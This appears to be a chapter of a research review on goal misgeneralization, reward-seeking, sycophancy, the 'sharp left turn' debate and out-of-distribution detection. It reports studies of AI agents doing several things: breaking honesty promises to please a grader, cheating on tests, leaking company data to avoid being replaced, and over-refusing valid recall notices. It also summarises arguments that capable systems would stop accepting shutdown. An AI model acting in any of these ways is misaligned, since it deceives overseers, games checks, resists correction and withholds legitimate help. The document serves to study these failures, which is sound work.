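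A simplified case shows how an agent can keep an old goal after learning a new one. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and independent of one another, that each feature's value starts at 0, and that training stops when the goal's value reaches 2. Training on a blue diamond raises blue and diamond to 1 each. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 1 each and leaves blue and diamond unchanged. The agent now values both objects at 2.

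If the first goal was instead a red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 1 after the first stage, so the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins. The second stage adds the remaining 1, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5, half of what cross would have reached without the earlier training. The red diamond is then worth 2.5 and the red cross 2, so this simplified agent prefers its old goal to the one it has just learned.

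The real agents learned some features faster than others. In the fitted saliency matrix, a cross has a strength of 8.9, a ring or a plus 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, a diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Training on a red cross therefore raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red, while training on a red diamond raises the value of red somewhat more than that of diamonds. The matrix also allows for what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another.

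They fitted the matrix, τ and the starting value to the observed choices, a total of 57 numbers for all 298 agents. They then compared the model with versions that each lacked one of its parts. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, and a perfect prediction has a loss of 0. For the last column, they fitted each version to one-stage agents only and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents.

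| Version of the model | Loss, fitted to all agents | Loss, one stage used to predict two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No feature confusion | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that adds up feature values could have scored better than 0.125 on the full set, and the full model comes fairly close to that limit. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The version that uses only the last stage did much worse, which is further evidence that early goals persist. The version that leaves out order did almost as well as the full model, so order has a real effect but accounts for little of the overall variation.

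In the simulation, when the training maze contains an unrewarded object, the values move towards the features of the goal and away from those of the other object. The more often the agent goes for that object, the further the values move away from its features. According to the model, an old goal loses value if the agent keeps meeting it in training and earns nothing for reaching it, but keeps its value if it is absent from training.

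The model resembles Rescorla and Wagner's theory of animal conditioning, which also predicts that an animal will learn little about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the outcome. But the model may not work as well outside mazes, since Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm, trained each agent once and used no more than two stages. The agents' goals were also combinations of a colour and a shape, which suits a model that adds up feature values. Brown and Young mention work suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of early goals and of conspicuous features.

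### Larger models and the grader

A language model can learn a proxy that a maze agent cannot. It can represent its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, and aim at whatever the grader rewards. Training with correct rewards cannot expose this reward-seeking.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish reward-seeking from the intended behaviour by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then follows its own grader's preference in the same situation, the belief about the grader has influenced the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues put the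 claims about preferences into training documents because a model might disbelieve them in a prompt or recognise the prompt as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A version from late in the run broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

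The late version broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards completion as it had before reading any documents. So its behaviour changed because it believed honesty would be rewarded, not because the completion documents taught it to break promises. The result for the early version is harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made it more honest, perhaps by mentioning honesty so often.

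A lower-stakes test gave a similar result. The documents described the grader and other authorities as having different preferences in programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 followed the preferences attributed to the grader more than earlier versions did. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' behaviour changed little over the run, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. However, the trend varied between evaluations, and the released o3 had further training that these versions lacked.

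Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests for a high score. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat.

In new situations, the CoinRun agent still runs right, while a reward-seeker does what it thinks the grader rewards, so the same model may stop in one setting and continue in another. Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking can itself depend on context, since a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments but not in ordinary chat.

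How far a tendency like this spreads in training depends on how common it is at the start and how much reward it brings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a rule inspired by population genetics that is much the same as the one used by Barzdukas and colleagues. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its share of the model's attempts times its average advantage in reward. By this rule, a habit that appears in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.1 gains 0.05 per batch, before scaling by a constant. A much better strategy with an advantage of 2 gains only 0.02 if it appears in 1% of attempts. But the strategy's gains grow as it becomes more common, and it may eventually overtake the habit.

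The report's developers found that a model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning predicts its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during reinforcement learning. They predicted these changes more accurately when they combined the behaviour's starting frequency with its reward advantage. This is compatible with the persistence of early goals in Brown and Young's mazes, because the second stage of training there usually gave the old goal no disadvantage. An early tendency can survive later training that never tests it, even if it could change quickly once the reward depended on it.

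*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such training pressures, and verifies it on different reinforcement learning pipelines. Variety in training may itself be such a pressure. It helped in CoinRun, but in the toy model of *Physics of RL* it favours reward-seeking, presumably because reasoning about reward is useful across environments.

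In this toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for it to dominate at the end. The boundary above which it dominates is nearly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor. Lowering the initial frequency would therefore only delay the problem until training became diverse enough.

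However, some skills also work across environments, as reward-seeking does. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic generalises well, and the same is probably true of much of the abstract reasoning that developers hope for. Varied training should favour these skills too. Another comment suggests that reward-seeking gains the advantage when transferring it to a new environment is easier for the model than learning the particular skills required there.

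## Whether skills carry further than values, and the case of helpfulness

Researchers chose the goals in the maze and game experiments for convenience, whereas developers of language models deliberately train helpfulness. In most training conversations, the helpful response is to do what the user asks, so compliance is a close proxy for helpfulness. But complying is not helpful when a request rests on a mistake or when fulfilling it would do harm.

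### One drug with two names

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five language models requests that wrongly treated one drug as two. They chose 50 drugs, some common and some rare, that each have one brand name and one generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. They asked each model for a persuasive letter warning people about new side effects of one and telling them to take the other instead. Because both were the same drug, the letter would mislead anyone who believed it. In earlier work, the researchers had found that all five models could match such names almost perfectly.

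OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. The smaller of two Llama 3 models from Meta complied with 47, and the larger one refused 21.

The researchers then told the models in the prompt that they were allowed to refuse. GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models behaved much as before. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and correctly explained why. The larger Llama model refused 46 and GPT-4o mini refused 31. The smaller Llama model also began to refuse, but 33 of its 50 responses were refusals that did not explain the flaw.

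Permission to refuse adds no medical knowledge, so GPT-4 and GPT-4o already knew enough to refuse most of these requests but did not do so until the prompt allowed it. This looks more like lacking a rule for when to stop helping than failing to notice that the requests were illogical. But a model that can match two names for the same drug in a quiz may not make the connection while writing a letter, and the further improvement from the reminder suggests that this was part of the problem. The reminder has limited practical use because someone has to know in advance which fact makes a request illogical.

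Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 examples. Each example paired a plain request with the response an OpenAI model gave when it had both hints, which taught the models to behave as if the hints were there. The researchers then tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o mini refused all 100 requests, up from 12 before the training, and gave the correct reason for 79. The Llama model refused 99, up from 30, and gave the correct reason for 70. Refusals also rose for requests about writers and their pseudonyms, performers, and geographical names. The new behaviour therefore carried over to other subjects, but all of these requests treated one thing as two, so the test did not cover other kinds of mistake.

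### Agreeing with the user

Chen and colleagues count these letters as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the facts. Sharma and colleagues had found this tendency in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task, and concluded that it probably comes from how developers train such models. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026), which summarises their work, describes how it might affect a patient who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A model may accept the patient's framing, list improbable routes of infection in an even-handed tone and add soothing words, whereas a skilled clinician would try to disconfirm the fear.

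Sycophancy can also interfere with skills a model plainly has. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) cites an experiment in which models did much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446.

The five models in the drug experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in medical conversations where the user pushes back harder with every turn. They introduced a measure called Resistance, which scores how far the model departs from the user's position at each turn. It can therefore detect a model that gives in gradually, while earlier measures recorded whether a model reversed its answer. They describe language models as increasingly sycophantic.

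It is debatable whether sycophancy is goal misgeneralization, because goal misgeneralization requires that the training feedback was correct. If raters preferred answers that agreed with them, the training objective itself rewarded agreement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* tentatively treats sycophancy as *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the literal objective but not the intention behind it. It cites early experiments in which larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, gave more sycophantic answers.

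InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, may be a better example of misgeneralization. It gave competent answers to questions its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues conjectured that the model had extended its helpfulness to requests the feedback did not cover, and that the feedback itself was not at fault. If they are right, a wider range of training requests might have solved the problem, but more careful raters would not have.

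*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests why helpfulness might spread like this. InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in English, but it also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step", and training tends to favour simple rules. If so, the same tendency could produce both the useful answers in French and the unwanted answers about crime. Each limit on helpfulness makes the rule more complicated, and the training data has to contain enough examples to teach that limit.

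### Refusing valid requests

Caution can also spread too far. Chen and colleagues gave their two fine-tuned models 20 requests that should have been answered. Ten concerned real drug recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration, five real government announcements, and five hypothetical situations in which an event had to be cancelled. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 of the 20 and the Llama model with 12. Both refused more often than before the fine-tuning, with the explanation that the request might be unrealistic.

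The researchers conclude that the training did not lead to over-refusal. That is hard to reconcile with refusal rates of 25% and 40%, although 20 requests are too few for a precise estimate. The refusals probably arose because all 300 requests in the training data deserved a refusal. A model could fit that data by refusing whenever two names meant the same thing, or by refusing any letter that urged people to give up one thing for another. Only the second rule would block a genuine recall notice, which resembles the misleading letters. Adding some valid letters to the training data would have distinguished the two rules.

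The usual tests of general ability did not reveal this problem. The models' scores on ten of them, including medical licensing exams, hardly changed after fine-tuning, presumably because few of the questions resemble a request for a warning letter.

Refusals that a model learned in chat can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar formats or to agent work. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, measured how far good conduct in general carries over from chat to agent work. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on short conversations that showed the intended behaviour and the reasoning behind it. They then tested the models as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The chat training reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour in both models, but much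 less in Qwen2.5-32B (from 68% to 48%) than in Qwen3-32B (from 54% to 14%).

### The argument that skills carry further

Some researchers expect this gap to widen as AI systems become more capable. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment (a system's tendency to do what its developers intend). He predicts that some AI system will eventually become good enough at fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, to threaten the whole world, and that its alignment will fail at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

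Soares argues that training on almost anything should push a system towards general ability. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because those lessons have a simple logical structure in common, just as the laws of arithmetic apply to every problem about sharing apples. But general ability can serve any objective, and Soares sees no comparable force that would push a system towards the objective its developers prefer.

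Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains an AI system in many games. The company teaches the system not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let certain characters remove it from a game. Soares expects the first lesson to survive the sharp left turn, because accurate beliefs are useful for nearly every goal. He expects the second to fail, because a system that has been shut down cannot pursue its goal. On this view, willingness to be shut down is among the first things a highly capable system would lose.

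*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, adds that capable systems can repair their own skills. Suppose a model has learned from a quirk in its training data to expect the answer to any logarithm problem to begin with a 2. When it uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and stop trusting its hunch. Now suppose flawed training has taught the model to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices this second tendency, it will judge the tendency by the values it already has, and there will be no failed calculation to show that those values are wrong. The model could want the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire.

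The essay also points out that a badly designed training environment still tends to teach useful skills. A developer who means to train a model on weather data but accidentally supplies the Spanish Wikipedia will still get a more knowledgeable model. A similar mistake in training meant to teach kindness may teach something else.

In several of the experiments, skills carried further than goals. The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies skillfully when it ran past the coin, and GPT-4 wrote fluent letters about a false distinction between drugs. But such cases cannot show that skills usually carry further, because researchers count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system remains competent. When skills fail first, as they did when Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, researchers put the result in another category. A fair comparison would need a sample of distribution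 shifts chosen without regard to the outcome.

The argument about self-correction also only works if errors of skill have visible consequences and the system has time to investigate them. A chatbot that gives a wrong logarithm in a single reply may never get feedback showing the error. If its weights stay fixed, it may make the same mistake with the next user.

A commenter on Soares's post questioned whether the ability to think accurately has to come with the coherent pursuit of goals, which would include avoiding shutdown. Even if the two share an underlying structure, one might arrive long before the other. The commenter compared this to physics, where matter and energy are equivalent but people who can produce enormous amounts of energy still cannot make matter in bulk.

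Soares concedes that the prediction is hard to test in advance, because he expects systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. Good results on current models would therefore be weak evidence against it. The results on drug letters and email agents cannot settle whether the turn will come, but they do show how far trained values carry over in current models, which varies a great deal with the training.

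### Better predictions, worse outcomes

A more limited argument is that a better model of the world can help an agent pursue a wrong goal more effectively. This does not depend on a sudden leap in ability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* illustrates the argument with an agent called PlaNet, which learns one model of how the world changes and another of how much reward each situation brings. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many possible plans, predicts where each would lead, and estimates its total reward.

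Suppose the tidying robot works like this, and its reward model gives 10 points for a clear floor in any room. When the robot predicts poorly how objects move, its plans clear a taped-off room in 3 out of 10 attempts. Better predictions raise that to 9 out of 10 but don't correct the reward model's mistake of giving 10 points for clearing that room, so the robot destroys evidence three times as often.

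This reasoning is sound for a system with separate parts for prediction and evaluation. It is less clear that a language model has such parts, although it may learn something equivalent. The argument also implies that better predictions help when the reward model is right, so it gives no reason to expect values to fail.

The same paper considers a system with two learned goals, honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, some money-making schemes will count as honest by its standard but not by ours. The more schemes the system can think of, the more likely it is to find one of these. Li and colleagues observed something similar when they trained models on a list of rules without explanations. The models sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harmful actions. When the researchers added explanations of the values behind the rules, the rate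 of this reasoning fell from 20% to 2% in Qwen2.5 and from 6% to 0% in Qwen3. Adding more detailed rules helped less, lowering the rates to 12% and 2%.

### Taste buds and condoms

Soares's main precedent for the sharp left turn is human evolution. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* explains the underlying idea with taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the food they most needed. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but people have the same taste buds, and a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate at that time. Yudkowsky concludes that it is best to think of organisms as carrying out their adaptations, not as trying to maximise their *fitness*, roughly their success in passing on their genes.

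Soares applies this to human intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever increased fitness, and it produced a species that can travel to the moon. People can now work out what would maximise their fitness, but they use condoms and would resist losing their enjoyment of good food. Their abilities generalised far beyond the ancestral environment, but the connection between their desires and fitness did not.

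Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), replies that evolution is too unlike AI training to support these conclusions. Each person's brain learns throughout life from the rewards and surprises of its own surroundings. Ancient and modern people are therefore the products of separate training runs, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently. This differs from the case of a network that is trained in one environment and then meets new inputs with its weights fixed.

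Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which began to preserve what individuals learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything that individuals learned was lost when they died. Once culture could preserve even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. AI developers do not discard learning on this scale, so they cannot make a similar sudden gain by starting to preserve it. Pope still thinks rapid progress is possible, for example if AI systems take over AI research, but expects it to be less abrupt.

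In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that understanding one development in human history does not make evolution irrelevant to every question about AI. Requiring a precedent's exact mechanism to apply to the new case would rule out most arguments from precedent.

Pope's reply weakens the case for a sudden leap more than it weakens the taste-bud example. Whether that example involves a distribution shift depends on what counts as the trained system. The brain keeps learning, but genes shaped by the ancestral environment build the taste buds, and those genes have hardly changed while diets have. Experiments with mazes and games show directly that a learned goal can outlast its usefulness, so that claim doesn't depend on evidence from evolution. The evolutionary precedent matters mainly for how far and how suddenly abilities might outrun values,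 where direct evidence is lacking.

Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI advances. Pope lists eight such methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent technical advances, and predicts that none of the advances will interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. But developers can apply these methods again to each new model, so the prediction could hold even if the values a method instils do not carry over to situations that the training left out.

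### The argument that values carry further

Millidge argues the opposite of what Soares predicts in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The essay starts with a conjecture from a paper on training language models. A reward model, which scores outputs, is said to usually generalise better than the policy that produces them. Reward models are often small additions to a large model, sometimes a single layer of connections, and developers seldom put much effort into training them. Judging an outcome therefore seems to require little beyond what the large model already knows. The model can easily learn what people value because people constantly discuss their values in the text it is trained on.

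Millidge also draws on mathematics, where checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, and on child development. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can get it. Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging an outcome than when trying to achieve one. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, but one unsure how to achieve something has to explore.

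Much of this is compatible with Soares's claims. Millidge is mainly concerned with whether a system can tell good outcomes from bad ones, and Soares with whether it will act on the difference. Soares accepts that language models can learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, but does not find this reassuring. The drug experiment shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge without acting on it, since GPT-4 could match the names but still complied with every request.

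However, the same experiment gives Millidge some support. The models needed only 300 examples to start acting on what they knew, and the change carried over from common drugs to writers' pseudonyms. This would be hard to explain unless the models already had a broad ability to recognise that two names meant the same thing. The refusals of genuine recall notices count against the suggestion that a system can safely assume the worst when unsure, since failing to pass on a valid medical warning can also do harm.

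Millidge also acknowledges that a policy trained hard against a reward model may learn to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores as good, and that it is unclear how to instil values in the part of a system that acts without explicit planning, where a stopping rule would often have to work.

### The same examples, different values

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that there may be no general answer to how far values carry, because this depends on what a model learned before. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred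 affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The conversations were consistent with both values, and the earlier documents determined which one the model extended to new subjects. The researchers used the same method on the Qwen email agents, with documents explaining, for example, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The documents and fine-tuning on short conversations together reduced the rate of harmful behaviour to 5% in Qwen2.5 and 7% in Qwen3. Neither alone came close. But when the researchers greatly increased the number of conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's rate fell almost to zero without the documents, so explanations may matter most when examples are scarce.

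These results fit alignment researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its aim. During training, reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. An assistant that earns a high score for a polite and accurate answer might become more polite, more accurate or more inclined to agree, depending on what produced the answer. We can't tell from the reward alone which of these the system has learned. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run right even though its reward came only from the coin.

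Turner's argument does not rule out that some systems come to aim at reward. When Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3, the later ones followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely than the earlier ones did. This is some evidence that a model able to reason about how it is scored can come to aim at reward.

All this evidence about goals comes from behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found in 2023 that every known example of goal misgeneralization came from a demonstration and that none had caused real-world harm. The examples conclusively showed only that behaviour had generalised in an unintended way, since nobody could establish what goal, if any, a system had learned. The review suggests that systems may not yet have been goal-directed enough for the problem to become serious. It also notes that a wrong goal often makes a system perform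 visibly badly, and developers are unlikely to release such a system. For example, a model that learned to call a tumour malignant whenever a ruler appeared in the photograph would fail on more varied images.

The studies of drug letters and email agents are more realistic than maze experiments, but they are also staged tests that measure only behaviour. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Soares and Millidge, because a system that shares its developers' values and one that has only learned to act on them in familiar settings can behave identically until the setting changes.

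*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. Supervision matters because values otherwise go uncorrected. A developer who sees a misleading letter about Tylenol can write 300 new examples and retrain the model. An agent working alone will still find out that its code does not run, but it may get no sign that it should have declined the task.

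## Why a model may not detect that conditions have changed

A system can respond to a sign that it should stop only if it detects the sign. The tidying robot missed such a sign when its vision system classified the police tape as litter. The design of an ordinary network does not prevent this mistake, because the network computes an answer for every input, including inputs unlike any it was trained on.

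### An answer for every input

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If there are K classes with scores f₁ to f_K, the probability of class k is

e^f_k / (e^f₁ + … + e^f_K).

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if the robot's classes are toy, cup, litter and dog, the network has to divide the total probability among those four, even when the object is police tape. The designers could add an "unfamiliar" class, but they would have to supply examples of it, and the network would learn whatever those examples had in common.

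A language model uses the same formula to choose the next token whether or not conditions have changed since training. It can write "I have never seen anything like this", but the probability of that sentence, like that of any other continuation, depends on how likely training made similar sentences.

One might hope that the robot would at least give the tape a low confidence in every class. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference x between their scores:

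confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference x between two scores into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when x is 1, and 0.99995 when x is 10. The formula does not include how many training examples were near the input.

Suppose a post office trains a neural network to tell letters from parcels by weight, using items of up to 2 kg. In the trained network, the score for "parcel" minus the score for "letter" equals the weight in kilograms minus 1. The network classifies a 2 kg item as a parcel with a confidence of 0.73. If an 11 kg dog climbs onto the scale, the difference between the scores is 10, and the network classifies the dog as a parcel with a confidence of 0.99995.

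Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks assigns high confidence to predictions on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input.

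The proof takes almost any input and multiplies it by larger and larger numbers, which moves it outward in a straight line. The line can't re-enter a region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one for good. From then on, the differences between the scores change at a constant rate, so one class's lead over the others keeps growing and its confidence approaches 1.

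The theorem has three conditions. The network must be of this piecewise straight-line kind, as many image classifiers are. In the final region, no two classes' scores may respond to the input in exactly the same way, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement. Finally, the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Image pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. It doesn't apply to language models either, because text can't be scaled up by multiplication.

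In practice, the limit on brightness gave little protection. The researchers multiplied images of random noise until a classifier assigned them 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then moved the results back into the valid range of brightness. Each of the four classifiers they tested still gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%.

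Adjusting the output afterwards does not solve the problem. One common adjustment is to divide all the scores by a constant, which makes the network less confident. If the post office divides by 10, the network still becomes 99.995% sure that an object is a parcel once it weighs 101 kg. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

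Changing the training helps more. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to divide its confidence equally among the classes on those images. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, without making more errors on its own task. But its average confidence on photographs of other kinds of objects stayed at 0.76, presumably because training on noise taught it little about unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

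This overconfidence is a property of the architecture. An older design, the radial basis function network, avoids it by computing its scores from the distance between the input and each training example. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, so the network assigns nearly equal probability to every class.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Neural networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight sets of images and text, then tested them on less familiar data, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and reviews by new users. The outputs moved closer to a single constant as the data became less familiar.

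This constant was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the answer with the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a standard classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the network's predictions drift towards a probability of 10% for each.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to a weakening signal. Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming signal by its weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training fits the weights to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers set the signal in one of the last layers to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

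This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues increase the size of an input without limit while keeping its content the same, which strengthens the signal. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis limits the size of the inputs and considers content that the weights do not match, which weakens the signal. A badly blurred photograph is therefore likely to produce a cautious output, whereas a faulty sensor reading a thousand times the true value may produce a very confident one.

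Unfamiliar inputs of normal size can also produce a strong signal. Kang and colleagues found this with images deliberately altered to mislead a classifier, and in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved the network's estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away, towards higher ages. The network may have learned to use rough texture as a sign of wrinkles. Police tape could also produce a strong signal in the robot if the tape closely matches the pattern the robot has learned for litter.

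A model's confidence may also fall too little on unfamiliar inputs to be a useful warning. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in the ordinary way, and its average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Even when the drift is strong, it is safe only if the designer has made the constant a safe answer. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that may decline to classify a photograph. It earns 1 point for a correct class, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class earns an average of

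0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

When a network is trained to predict the reward for each option, its predictions approach −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining as photographs become less familiar, which makes declining the best choice. In the experiments, the network declined more often on less familiar photographs. A standard classifier did about as well on familiar photographs but almost never declined on unfamiliar ones, because declining was never the correct label in its training.

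The robot's default could be just as unsafe. If 95% of the objects it met in training needed tidying, its default is to guess a 95% probability of that for every object. The weaker the signal from an unfamiliar scene, the closer the robot comes to tidying by default. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions, so it is uncertain how far this applies to an agent that takes many steps.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

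Developers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. A natural choice is a density model, which learns how probable different inputs are under the training distribution. The system would then stop or call a person whenever the density model gave an input a low probability.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that density models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 could rate photographs of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photograph they were trained on. The models seemed to have learned low-level statistics of the images rather than their content. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that this failure is especially common when the new data are simpler than the training data.

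Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute the failure to detect unfamiliar inputs to a difference between the most probable inputs and the typical ones. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model has learned this perfectly from sequences of 100 tosses. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sequence has about ten tails. Each tail makes a sequence nine times less probable, so any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads. Such sequences are typical only because there are so many of them. A detector that rejects improbable sequences would therefore accept 100 heads, even though it is probably unlike anything in the training data.

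Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose rejecting an input if the model's rating of it is too far above or below the ratings it gives to training data. This test worked in several of the cases where the simpler method had failed. But an unfamiliar input can also have an ordinary rating. For example, ninety heads followed by ten tails would pass the test, although hardly anyone would believe the tosses were random.

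No detector of this kind can be guaranteed to work in every setting. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a learner that must detect inputs from classes unknown during training. They identify a condition that any successful method needs, and use it to prove that in some settings no method can reliably learn the task. Familiar examples cannot show which of two detectors is right about police tape, as with the two policies in the coin game.

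Fang and colleagues point out that some assumptions behind these theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also find the existing theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in many applications. The theory is pessimistic partly because it requires a fixed number of training examples to be enough for every problem of a given kind. When Garov and Chaudhuri let the number vary by problem, several of the negative results become positive. This guarantee is weaker because developers would know that enough data will eventually produce a good detector, but not how much they need.

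### Dates after the training cutoff

Some changes do not show in the input. A language model's training data end at a *knowledge cutoff*, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. A question about who holds a political office reads the same before and after an election, though the correct answer may be different, so a detector of unfamiliar input would not flag it. The drift towards a constant guess does not help either, because Kang and colleagues assume that inputs change while the correct answer to each input stays the same.

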